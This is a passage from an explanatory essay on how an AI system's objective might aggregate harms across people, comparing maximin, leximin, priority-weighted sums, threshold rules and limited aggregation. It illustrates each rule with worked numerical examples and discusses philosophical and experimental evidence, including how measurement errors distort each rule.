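Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne note in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that Scanlon would rescue Jones whether or not he was the worst-off person, so the case does not support maximin. Scanlon's choice depends on how much each person stands to lose from it. Between A and D, the one person can complain of 20 extra points under A and each of the others of 10 under D, so D is better, however many others there are. Between A and B, the one person can complain of a single point under A and each of the others of 50 under B, so A is better. Justifiability to each person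 therefore ranks the four options D, A, B, C. This ranking avoids the verdict that makes maximin and leximin hardest to accept, which is that B is better than A.

Comparing complaints in pairs has its own problem, however. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the comparisons can run in a circle. Three people and three options are enough:

| Option | Harm to Kim | Harm to Lee | Harm to Max |
|---|---|---|---|
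| P | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Q beats P, because Kim's complaint of 10 against P is larger than Max's complaint of 6 against Q. R beats Q, because Lee's complaint of 10 against Q is larger than the further 6 points of harm Max would suffer under R. But P beats R, because Max's complaint against R is 12 and nobody's complaint against P is more than 10. Each step from P to Q to R harms Max less than the harm it prevents, but the total harm to Max is larger than either of the harms prevented.

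One repair is to measure each person's complaint against the best that person could get from any available option. The largest complaints are then 10 under P, 10 under Q and 12 under R. The second-largest complaints break the tie between P and Q, and Q wins because its second-largest is 6 and P's is 10. But if P becomes unavailable, the best that Max can get is 6, so his complaint against R falls from 12 to 6, and R wins. Removing an option that had already lost has changed the winner. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about how bad this is. Two of the three think that a theory of what is permissible must not behave this way, and one thinks it may. Designers need a view on this too, because scores from the harm formula of Beckers and colleagues can shift in the same way when the list of alternatives changes.

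### Do small harms add up?

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian philosopher, defends the conclusion that Scanlon rejects. In "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997), he argues that enough headaches can be worse than a death. His argument proceeds in small steps, which harm scores can illustrate. One harm of 60 seems less bad than harms of 50 to each of ten people. Those seem less bad than harms of 40 to each of 100 people, and so on, with each step lowering the harm by 10 and multiplying the number of people by ten, until 100,000 people each suffer a harm of 10. If "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next, a single harm of 60 is less bad than 100,000 harms of 10. A few more steps would reach harms as small as headaches.

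Someone who thinks ten harms of 50 are not enough to outweigh one of 60 can substitute a thousand or a billion, and the chain still reaches the smallest harm, just with more people. To block the argument, an opponent has to either find a step where no number of the smaller harms would outweigh the larger one, although the two are close in size, or deny that the comparisons carry over from one end of the chain to the other. Limited aggregation does the latter, since it lets smaller harms add up to outweigh a larger one only when they are close enough in size, as neighbouring harms on the chain are but the two ends are not. Norcross also appeals to the risks of death that people already accept for convenience, for instance in setting speed limits.

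Many people feel that 15 minutes of lost football, however many people lose it, cannot add up to anything like Jones's injury. An obvious objection is that nobody can picture a hundred million people, so this feeling may be worthless as evidence. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* challenges this objection with the case of a stage manager who is busy chatting and starts a show a few minutes late for an audience of a googol people (10 to the power of 100). If small harms add up, the delay is a catastrophe far beyond any in history, yet it seems to matter very little. Either that reaction is badly wrong or the harms do not add up. If the reaction is wrong, intuitions about huge crowds also give no support to rescuing one injured person at the crowd's expense.

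The paper favors the view that harms to different people never sum. It likens the moral importance of what happens to people to sprinting ability, since two slow runners do not add up to one fast runner. This shows that some quantities don't add across people, but it hardly shows that harm is one of them, and the paper concedes that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one does not. The paper's dilemma is more useful, because it gives both sides reason to distrust the kind of judgment an engineer relies on when checking an aggregation rule by whether its result for ten million users feels right.

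### Priority that can be outweighed

The argument for priority-weighted rules comes mainly from Derek Parfit's lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1991). Parfit claims that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares being worse off to being high on a mountain, where people find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

This separates priority from equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake must say that option C is in one way better than A, because C gives the 999 people unharmed in A the same harm of 60 as A's one victim, even though no one gains from this. On Parfit's view, C is in no way better. Maximin doesn't favor C either, but it ranks A and C as equally good, so it ignores the harm to the 999.

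Parfit's argument supports only extra weight for the worse off. He says that large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and he doesn't propose a curve. He also bases the extra weight on how badly off people are, so it would go to Ana, whereas a curve applied to harm scores would give it to Ben.

If Jones's harm has any finite weight, a large enough audience will outweigh it. Suppose his harm is 60 and each viewer's is 1. A power rule with *p* = 4 rescues him only if fewer than about 13 million people are watching. Raising *p* to just over 4.5 would rescue him even with an audience of 100 million, but no fixed power does so for every audience. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard this as a real defect, because it lets trivial benefits to enough very affluent people outweigh any benefit to someone in abject poverty.

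### The two tyrannies

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show how hard it is for a rule to protect Jones from any number of viewers without also letting his smallest gain override everybody else's largest. A rule allows the tyranny of aggregation if it lets tiny gains to many well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst-off person, and the tyranny of non-aggregation if it lets a tiny gain to the worst-off person justify a substantial sacrifice by any number of others.

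Each tyranny has a condition that rules it out, at least in extreme cases. For harm scores, the conditions are these:

- **Minimal non-aggregation**: there is some severe level of harm, some mild level, and some pair of amounts, one larger than the other, such that taking the larger amount off the most harmed person is worth adding the smaller amount to each of the least harmed. This holds however many of them there are, provided that the first person stays above the severe level and the others stay below the mild one.
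- **Minimal aggregation**: for at least one size of population, a small enough loss to one person is worth a large enough gain to everyone else.

Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that no transitive ranking satisfies both of these together with weak Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and replication invariance. Replication invariance is the duplication principle from Sakamoto's derivation of leximin.

The later paper with Vallentyne illustrates the conflict with 500 people. With its figures converted to harm scores, 100 people start at 200 and the other 400 at 0. Suppose relieving one of the 100 by 3 points justifies adding 1 point of harm to each of the 400. Doing this once for each of the 100 leaves them at 197 and the 400 at 100. If every step was an improvement, the starting point cannot be better than the end.

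Consider a case with five people. One option gives them harms of 200, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 197, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The first option is surely better, because it spares four people 100 points each and adds only 3 points to the fifth person's harm. The starting point of the chain consists of 100 copies of the first option, and its end consists of 100 copies of the second. By replication invariance, the starting point is better than the end after all.

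The contradiction arises because each of the 100 people gains only once, while the same 400 people lose every time. Sakamoto's steps from option A to option B relied on the same accumulation of losses. The example also requires few assumptions. In this version, Fleurbaey and colleagues assume only that "better than" never forms a cycle, which is weaker than full transitivity, and they use neither weak Pareto nor Pigou–Dalton.

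The sum rule and priority-weighted rules violate minimal non-aggregation, and leximin violates minimal aggregation. A rule can satisfy both conditions if it gives up replication invariance, but then its ranking can change when every person is duplicated. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe such a rule, which gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, so that the worst-off person always has more weight than everyone else combined. It ranks wellbeing levels of 3 and 10 above levels of 5 and 5, by weighted totals of 16 to 15. When each person has an identical twin, it reverses that ranking, by 75 to 66. An AI service with this objective would trade off harms to its users differently simply because it had more users of the same kinds.

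Weights that grow more gradually do not solve this problem. Sakamoto considers a rule whose weights fall by about 1% with each rank. In a population of a million, this rule prefers everyone having a wellbeing of 100 to one person having 90, 999 having 100 and the other 999,000 having 300. Sakamoto also proves that, even without replication invariance, the contradiction returns if large gains to some fixed number of people, say 1,000, must always outweigh one person's small loss. Requiring large gains to a fixed share of the population instead can avoid the contradiction.

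Two other ways to avoid the conflict also fail. The first is to limit the protection to cases in which a large number of badly-off people benefit. *Population-Adjusted Egalitarianism* (2018) shows that this too leads to egalitarian rules if the ranking has to be consistent across population sizes. The second is to stop ranking outcomes and say only which are permissible. The 500-person case has 101 outcomes, counting the start. The protection of the most harmed forbids each of the first 100 because the next one is available, and the aggregation condition forbids the last because the first is available. A system that filtered out impermissible options before choosing, as in Baum and Slavkovik's three steps, would have no options left.

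### What people choose

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and experimenters have tested their predictions since the 1980s. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups agree on a principle for distributing income before the members learned which income they would draw. The most popular principle was to maximise the average income subject to a guaranteed floor. Very few groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. These results match neither prediction, though they are closer to Harsanyi's.

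Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, found more support for maximin. They recruited between 33 and 36 people in the United States for each of five versions of a task. Participants saw 20 tables showing how much two hotel guests would enjoy each of four drinks, and chose one drink for both guests. In one table, a drink gave the guests 5 and 8, while another gave them 4 and 11. Maximin selects the first of these drinks, and the sum rule selects the second. Maximin fitted the choices best both when the participant was the hotel manager and when the participant said what a robot manager should serve.

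In the fifth version, participants were one of the two guests but did not know which. Gates and colleagues fitted a single model to all the choices in this version, which gave a weight of 0.52 to maximin and 0.48 to the sum. The veil of ignorance thus moved people away from maximin, the rule Rawls expected it to produce.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, seem to have found the opposite. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people for a game in which four players harvest trees, some from much poorer fields than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among participants who did not know their own position as among those who did.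 In the next three studies, the odds were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high.

The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differ. People without a veil knew which principle would pay them more in the harvesting game, but had nothing at stake in the drinks task. A veil can make self-interested people more generous to the worst off and make impartial people slightly less so.

In the first harvesting study, unprompted mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5%, even though Rawls and Harsanyi both treated the choice as a problem about risk. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged later moved to a position where that principle would leave them worse off. Among these participants, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30%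 of those who had known their position when they chose.

The fifth study is a reason for caution because the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". With 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the word "disadvantaged" may also partly explain the effect in the other four studies. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in a wider range of cultures.

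In a newer experiment, reported in *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the other two. The second cut it by $1 for that first group and $101 for each of the others, and the third cut it by $51 for every group. The sum rule picks the second proposal. The Nash product, which falls between adding and maximin, multiplies the groups' benefits together and picks the third. Multiplying benefits gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so the Nash product is a form of priority weighting.

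When the two rules disagreed, the Nash product's choice received 54% to 76% of responses, depending on which charts people saw, and the sum rule's received 11% to 18%. Random guessing would have given each a third. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin when those two differed. This is the best evidence here for giving people who are worse off extra weight but not absolute priority, although all the participants were American adults.

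Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 favoured the Nash product over the sum even more often than people did. But in one set of scenarios where both rules picked the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only when the prompt described how to compute the product. So its agreement with people where the rules differed didn't mean that it was using a rule that people use. Models have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

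These experiments can show which rules people would find acceptable, which matters to a developer who has to defend an objective to the public, but they cannot show that a popular rule is right. They also provide little evidence about A and D, because no participant had to decide whether to harm 999 people a little in order to reduce the harm to one person. Gates and colleagues used two recipients, Weidinger and colleagues four, and Moore and colleagues three groups of equal size, and all of them asked about sharing out benefits.

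Larger surveys would still face the problem of the two tyrannies. Sakamoto cites several economic experiments to support balancing the interests of majorities and minorities, which suggests that many people would accept both minimal aggregation and minimal non-aggregation. If they also accept the theorem's other conditions, no rule can satisfy all their judgments, and the developer still has to decide which to override.

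## How do threshold rules limit harm to one person while still counting numbers?

A threshold rule counts harm differently on either side of a threshold. It is meant to protect one person from severe harm without letting that person control every decision. The threshold can be a level of harm that nobody may exceed, a level below which harm counts for nothing, a gap between people, or a ratio between one person's loss and another's. The theorem about the two tyrannies still applies, so each of these rules must have a drawback, which usually appears in cases close to the threshold.

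### A cap on anyone's harm

The simplest design sets a cap *c* and minimises the total harm among the options that keep everyone at or below it:

minimise *h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ, subject to max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) ≤ *c*.

A driving planner that enforces a maximum acceptable risk works this way. With *c* at 60, all four options are within the cap, and A has the lowest sum. With *c* at 59.5, only B and D are within the cap, and D has the lower sum. Lowering the cap by half a point therefore adds 10 points of harm for each of 999 people. If D were unavailable, the same change would put B ahead of A, which is the verdict that makes maximin hard to accept.

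At 30, the cap rejects all four options, so the system needs a fallback, and several reasonable-looking fallbacks select different options. Dropping the cap and using the sum selects A. Minimising the number of people over the cap leaves A and D tied at one each, and the sum then selects A. Minimising the largest harm selects D, and so does minimising the total excess over the cap, by 10 points to 30. The fallback deserves at least as much thought as the cap, because it determines the choice when every option is bad. The cap also gives no extra weight to harms below it, so an optimizer can choose an option that leaves someone with a harm just under the cap.

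### A floor under small harms

A rule with a floor *f* leaves out small harms by adding up only those above *f*. With *f* at 10, D's total is 40 and A's is 60, while B and C keep their full totals, so the order is D, A, B, C. With *f* at 9, D's 999 harms of 10 all count again, and A returns to first place.

Counting only the part of each harm above the floor avoids this jump, since with the floor at 10 a harm of 11 counts as 1, but it hardly changes the verdicts. D still overtakes A only when *f* passes 9.98, because even tiny remainders add up across 999 people. Both versions can also ignore harms that no one would call small. With *f* at 50, both give leximin's order of D, B, A, C, because neither counts the harm of 50 that each of 999 people suffers under B.

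### Switching between maximin and the sum

Operational researchers, who build mathematical models for planning problems, have tried using maximin in some situations and the sum in others. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, start from a proposal for two people. The rule is maximin while the gap between the two is smaller than a set size Δ, and the sum once the gap is larger. For harm scores, it minimises

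- 2 × (the larger harm) − Δ, if the two harms differ by less than Δ;
- the total harm, otherwise.

Subtracting Δ makes the two formulas agree when the gap between the two harms equals Δ. Suppose Δ is 20 and a hospital can leave two patients with harms of 40 and 40, 45 and 30, or 45 and 5. The scores are 60, 70 and 50, and lower is better. The first option beats the second despite its higher total, because both gaps are below Δ and the rule therefore compares only the worse-off patient's harm. The third option beats the first because sparing one patient 5 points would add 35 to the other's harm, and it beats the second because one patient is better off and the other is no worse off. Hooker and Williams have in mind cases like the third, where one patient is so hard to treat that helping her further takes too much from everybody else.

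*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives a formula for any number of people. Converted to harm scores, the rule minimises the sum of min(*H*, *h*ᵢ + Δ) over everyone, where *h*ᵢ is person *i*'s harm and *H* is the largest harm. A harm within Δ of *H* counts as *H*, and any smaller harm counts as itself plus Δ.

| Δ | A | B | C | D | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50,009 | 60,000 | 10,030 | A, D, B, C |
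| 20 | 20,040 | 59,000 | 60,000 | 30,010 | A, D, B, C |
| 45 | 45,015 | 59,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | D, A, B, C |
| 60 | 60,000 | 59,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | D, B, then A and C tied |

Δ has a practical advantage over the exponent of a power rule because it is in the same units as the harms. Hooker and Williams accept that its value is a matter of judgement, and suggest working out what several values would imply in typical cases, asking the people concerned which results they prefer, and then applying the chosen value consistently.

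However, the formula has a flat region where more harm doesn't change the score. At Δ = 45, option D scores 40,000, and its score would stay the same if the harm to each of the other 999 people rose from 10 to 40. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, show the same thing with three people and Δ = 3. If the worst-off person has a wellbeing of 0, the score stays constant as the wellbeing of the other two varies between 0 and 3. A small bonus for total wellbeing would break such ties, but it would ignore how that wellbeing is distributed.

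Chen and Hooker's solution is to fix people's levels of wellbeing one at a time, starting with the worst-off, as in the leximin method. Each stage also takes total wellbeing into account, and once the next person is more than Δ above the worst-off, the method sets the remaining levels by maximizing the total. On a healthcare problem and a problem of locating emergency shelters, the method took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds for each value of Δ. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) also replaces maximin with a lexicographic rule, but Chen and Hooker point out that its method needs a priority order among the parties in advance, which many applications lack.

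Chen and Hooker also correct an earlier claim that the formula satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which it does for two people but not for three. If the harms are 10, 9 and 5 and Δ = 3, moving one point from the second person to the third gives 10, 8 and 6, and the score worsens from 28 to 29. The second person's relief doesn't change the score because she is still within 3 points of the most harmed person, but the third person's extra harm does. The formula does satisfy a weaker principle, which covers transfers where everyone below one line shares the benefit equally and everyone above another line shares the loss.

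The more basic problem for a safety objective is that a large gap between people moves this rule towards the sum, so a victim whose harm is far worse than anyone else's gets less protection. At Δ = 20, the rule ranks the four options as the sum does. *Operational Research* (2023) describes the reverse design, which uses the sum until inequality becomes too great and then brings in maximin. One way to write it for harm scores is to minimise the sum of max(*h*ᵢ, *H* − Δ). At Δ = 20, D scores 20,020 and A scores 40,020, and D stays ahead until Δ reaches about 50. This design fits the aim of preventing isolated severe harm much better. It still has a flat region, since at Δ = 50 the harm to each of the 999 people in A could rise from 0 to 10 without changing the score. It also ranks B above A when Δ is below 10.

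Some proposals switch rules according to how well society is doing overall. Hospitals, for example, often give priority to the sickest patients in normal times and to those most likely to survive in a crisis. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that a simple switch can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.2 and 0.6, and the only ventilator would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5. The rule is to maximise the average chance in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and the minimum chance otherwise (maximin). Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces a welfare of 0.55, the average chance, so there is no crisis and the rule should have been maximin. Maximin gives it to the weaker patient and produces a welfare of 0.3, the minimum chance, so there is a crisis and the rule should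 have been to maximise the average.

Echenique and colleagues give the worst-off person smoothly increasing weight as welfare rises. Because welfare also depends on that weight, they require the welfare level used to set the weight to match the level it produces. In the simplest version, welfare is the average divided by (1 + the average − the minimum). The stronger patient then gets the ventilator, because that choice gives welfare of about 0.41, compared with 0.39 for the alternative. An AI system that relaxes its protections in an emergency needs a similar check, because its own choice may help determine whether there is an emergency.

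### Adding severe harms and averaging the rest

Sakamoto proposes a rule that satisfies minimal non-aggregation together with a principle he calls ratio aggregation, under which one person's small loss must not block large enough gains to some fixed share of the population. His function has two parts, a total shortfall for people below a line and an average for everyone. For harm scores with a line at *t*, the rule minimises

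λ × (total harm in excess of *t*) + (1 − λ) × (average harm),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. One person's severe harm enters the first part in full. The crowd's small harms enter only the average, which cannot exceed the harm to a typical member however large the crowd is. With *t* at 30 and λ at 0.2, the rule rescues Jones from the transmitter room no matter how many people are watching the football.

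The same settings give scores of about 6 for A, 10 for D, 4,042 for B and 6,048 for C. D ranks above A once λ exceeds one third. Above that value, relieving one person of 20 points beyond the line justifies 10 points of harm to each of the others, even if there are a billion others.

The rule violates replication invariance, since duplicating the population can change the ranking. With λ at 0.2, A beats D for 1,000 people. If every person is duplicated, the sum includes two severe harms while the average stays the same, and D wins, 12.02 to 12.05. Sakamoto allows λ to vary with population size, but no choice of λ can restore replication invariance without breaking one of the other principles.

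His own example of what can go wrong is a nation called Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's story of a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The threshold is a wellbeing of 0 and λ is 0.2. In one outcome, one person is at 0 and everyone else is at 100, which scores 80. In another, that person is at −100 and everyone else is at 200, which scores about 140. The second outcome ranks higher, even though it puts one person far below the threshold, because everyone else gains so much.

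To prevent this, Sakamoto suggests passing each person's wellbeing through a curve with an upper limit before taking the average. If the curve is 100 × (1 − e^(−*u*/100)), the crowd's gain from 100 to 200 adds less than 19 points to the score, while the victim's loss subtracts 20. The drawback is that gains to people above the line count for less. Raising everyone else from 500 to 1,000 would count for less than 3 points of relief to one person below it. Sakamoto acknowledges this drawback and replies that human wellbeing probably has natural limits, so such large gains may not be possible. Harm scores already have one limit, since nobody's harm can fall below 0.

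Even without the curve, in a population of 1,000 with λ at 0.2, a point of harm beyond the line counts 251 times as much as a point below it. In a population of a million, it counts about 250,000 times as much. An error in placing the line therefore matters more as a system gains users.

### A penalty for singling out a group

Suppose a policy does one point of harm to each of 1,000 people out of 100,000. Beckers and colleagues observe that we would feel quite differently about it if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if they were effectively chosen at random. Their model adds up everyone's harm, then adds a fixed penalty α if any group on a prepared list has an average harm more than β above the general average. They suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people. The penalty would then apply exactly when the most harmed person's harm exceeds the general average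 by more than β, because that person counts as a group of one.

| Option | Total harm | Largest harm minus average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 59.94 |
| B | 50,009 | 8.99 |
| C | 60,000 | 0 |
| D | 10,030 | 29.97 |

With β at 40 and α at 100,000, only A incurs the penalty, and D ranks first. With β at 20, D also incurs it, and the order becomes B, C, A, D. The rule then ranks C above D even though everyone is better off under D. The penalty applies only to disproportionate harm, so an option that harms everyone can avoid it.

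At β = 5, only C avoids the penalty. If C is unavailable, the other three options each carry the same extra 100,000, so the penalty doesn't change their ranking and the plain sum selects A. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that their rule reduces to the plain sum when every policy harms a listed group. That could happen often, because in a large population almost any policy will leave someone with harm well above the average. A penalty that grew with the size of the excess would continue to distinguish A from D, but a steep enough one would still favour C.

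### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation sets its threshold by comparing people's claims with one another. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two judgements that many people share. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. On his principle, a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it, and the right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

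Let *r* be the lowest ratio at which a claim still counts. Choosing A over D would cause the one person to lose 20 points, while choosing D over A would cause each of the other 999 to lose 10. If *r* is one half or less, the 999 claims count and A wins by 9,990 to 20; otherwise, none of them counts and D wins. Voorhoeve also strengthens the claims of people who are worse off, so D would start to win at a somewhat lower *r*. A beats B at any *r*, because the one person's claim to B is 1 point and the others' claims to A are 50 each.

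The ratio need not be arbitrary. Voorhoeve reasons, as Lazar explains in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, that you would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so you can't complain when someone else ranks the stranger's life above your headache. You would have no duty to give up your legs for the stranger, so your claim to keep them counts. Mann (2026) also defends the view as a middle ground between adding up all claims and adding up none.

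Its critics have found several problems, which one example can illustrate. Let *r* be one tenth. One person has a claim of 95, ten people have claims of 10 each, and 110 people have claims of 1 each. The system can help only one of these groups. The ten beat the one, by 100 to 95. The 110 beat the ten, by 110 to 100. But the one beats the 110, because a claim of 1 is too weak to count against a claim of 95.

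Patrick Tomlin, who criticizes the view in other respects, replies in *On Limited Aggregation* that a cycle is a problem for "better than" but not for "ought to be chosen over". Even a utilitarian's choices between pairs can form a cycle, for example if one candidate for a prize would be miserable to lose it to a particular rival. Lazar would treat a cycle as a tie between claims and then choose whatever produces the most weighted wellbeing. These are good replies for a person making a choice, but they help less with an AI objective that gives each option a single score. Such scores cannot form a cycle, so the system would have to apply the rule to all its options at once.

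The result then depends on which groups can be helped. When all three can be, the claim of 95 disqualifies the claims of 1, and the ten win. If the one person can't be helped, the 110 win, even though nobody was going to help that person anyway. The philosopher John Halstead added that a follower of this view should pay to find out whether the one person can be helped, despite having no intention of helping them. Lazar's version avoids this reversal. A claim of 1 gives way to the claim of 95, which gives way to the ten together, so he lets the ten defeat the 110 whether or not the one person can be helped. He admits that other reversals remain, and defends them by arguing that a choice also expresses respect or disrespect for the people passed over.

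Tomlin's own objection is that when groups contain claims of different strengths, adding the same claims to both sides can reverse the result. In the case of the one person against the ten, the ten win by 100 to 95. Now ten claims of 1 are added to each side. The new claims on the one person's side count, because the strongest claim against them is a 10, so that side rises to 105. The new claims on the other side don't count, because the claim against them is the 95, so that side stays at 100 and loses.

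A designer could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side. That fixes this case, but it means that adding someone with a very strong claim to a group can make the group lose. The 110 people with claims of 1 beat the ten by 110 to 100. If the person with the claim of 95 joins the 110, the claims of 1 no longer count, and the larger group loses by 95 to 100.

Joe Horton presents a similar point as a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. In some versions of the view, a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group gained more and stronger claims. In others, two groups that each lose can win when they are combined, even though the groups that beat them are combined too. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) replies that one of these results is avoidable and the other is not devastating. That reply may be enough for a theory of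 rescue, but it is less reassuring for a deployed system, since nearly every large decision involves mild inconveniences on all sides.

*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) responds by replacing the ratio with a fixed line. Claims above the line all add up, and claims below it never count against them. The line is drawn at harms that threaten what people need for the basic activities of a good life, such as thinking, moving about and forming relationships. If the line falls between 1 and 10, the ten beat the one in every case above, whatever else is on the list. This is in effect the floor rule applied to claims, and it has the same weaknesses. If a one-inch cut is just serious enough to count and a 0.9-inch cut is not, preventing a single one-inch cut takes priority over preventing any number of 0.9-inch cuts. The rule breaks Norcross's chain of small steps at this point.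 Liao and Lim accept the result, arguing that a harm above the line differs in kind because it can affect basic functioning.

They also reject the compromise of using small harms to break ties. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life and prevent liver spots in five others, or save a different person's life and prevent liver spots in ten others. A tie-break would deny the first person any chance of rescue in order to spare five more people liver spots. They would allow either choice. Their rule therefore gives an optimizer no reason to prevent minor harms, even when nothing more serious is at stake.

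A last objection to limited aggregation adapts Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being who gains so much from resources that utilitarianism would require giving it everything. In this version, the being has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes each morning over a life of trillions of years. If harms add up within a life, its total claim can become so strong that a claim to be spared days of torture no longer counts against it. The rule would then require curing its eyesight rather than saving any number of people from days of torture.

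Nobody lives that long, but an AI system that totals each user's harm over time could make the same mistake. An annoyance of 0.1 points a day adds up to about 1,095 points over 30 years. With *r* at one tenth, a harm of 60 to someone else would not count against that total, even if a million people each suffered one. One reply is to compare people's harms moment by moment, but this abandons the common idea that harms can be added within a life but not between lives. Another is to count every serious harm, however strong the competing claim. Enough victims could then outweigh the annoyed user, but the user would still take priority over a single victim.

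## What happens when the worst-off person's harm cannot be reduced or is measured wrongly?

Under maximin, every choice depends only on the person with the highest harm score. This works as intended if the score is accurate and the system can lower it without sacrificing too much elsewhere. It goes wrong if help reduces the harm only slightly or not at all, or if the score is mistaken. Even someone who thinks it morally right to put the worst-off person first should worry about mistaken scores, because they can give priority to someone who isn't the worst off.

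### Help that barely works

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised the first problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require these procedures, because any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people who remain better off than she is.

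Suppose a care system has 1,000 hours to divide among 1,000 patients. For 999 of them, harm starts at 50 and falls by 5 with each hour of care they receive. The last patient has a harm of 80, which *h* hours of care lower to 60 + 20/(1 + *h*). Her first hour lowers her harm from 80 to 70, but her hundredth lowers it only from 60.200 to 60.198. Her harm never falls below 60, so she is always the worst-off patient, and maximin gives her all 1,000 hours. She ends at 60.02 while everyone else stays at 50. Leximin does the same, since there is never a tie to break. The sum rule gives her only one hour, because after that an hour reduces harm more for any of the other patients.

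Rawls replied that such cases do not come up in practice, because in a close-knit society the position of the worst off improves as the better off do better. Arrow thought this plainly false, and pointed out that a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if Rawls were right, maximin and the sum rule would lead to the same policies, so the choice between them would not matter. Even if Rawls were right about society, his reply would not apply to the care system, because time spent on one patient cannot be spent on another.

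### Harm that nothing changes

If the worst-off person's harm is the same under every option, maximin ranks all the options equally, because it is not separable. Adding a 1,001st person whose harm is 100 under all four options makes maximin rank C, where everyone else suffers 60, equal to D. Leximin skips the tied score and still ranks the options D, B, A, C.

Hibbard's worry that some people may be inconsolable is therefore a good objection to maximin but a weaker one to leximin. Leximin avoids the problem only if the inconsolable person's harm is exactly the same under every option. If one option would lower it from 100 to 99.99, that small difference decides the choice, as it would under maximin.

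### Scores that are wrong

Now suppose that a million people all have a true harm of 50, and that the system measures each of them with an independent, normally distributed error. The standard deviation is 5 points, so about two thirds of the scores are within 5 points of the truth. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of *n* such errors, in standard deviations:

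(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

For a million people this comes to 4.87, or about 24 points, and by their companion formula the standard deviation of that largest error is only 1.2 points. The person the system ranks as worst off therefore scores about 74 but is really no worse off than anyone else. The expected largest error grows slowly with the number of users, from about 16 points for 1,000 people to 28 for 100 million.

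The same errors have little effect on a sum, because most of them cancel. The total is typically off by about 5,000 points out of 50 million, or 0.005 points per person. This depends on the errors being independent. If the model that predicts harm overestimates everyone's harm by 5 points, the total is 5 million points too high, although the order of people's scores stays the same.

Measurement errors can hide a real victim. If one of the million has a harm of 59 and the rest have 50, as in option B, the victim has less than 1 chance in 500 of getting the highest score. Maximin does much better when real differences are large compared with the errors. If true harms are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10, the highest scorer is on average about 54 points above the mean, and about 44 of those points reflect a real difference in harm.

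Errors of this size can change how maximin ranks the four options for 1,000 people. They raise the expected largest score to about 66 for B and 76 for C, but leave it at about 60 for A and 40 for D, where one victim is harmed far more than anyone else. Maximin then ranks A above B nearly nine times in ten, although it ranks B above A on the true harms. This reversal, which many people would welcome, happens only because 999 people in B have harms close to the largest, and any of them might be scored much too high.

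Leximin rarely helps here, because continuous errors almost never produce the exact ties it needs. Even if two options do the same harm to each of a million people, independent errors make their highest scores differ by about 1.4 points on average. Errors also undermine leximin in a case it otherwise handles well, where no option changes the worst-off person's harm. If the system predicts her harm separately for each option, it might get 103 for A, 98 for B, 95 for C and 101 for D when the true figure is 100 for all four. Leximin then picks C. Over many predictions, it picks each option about a quarter of the time.

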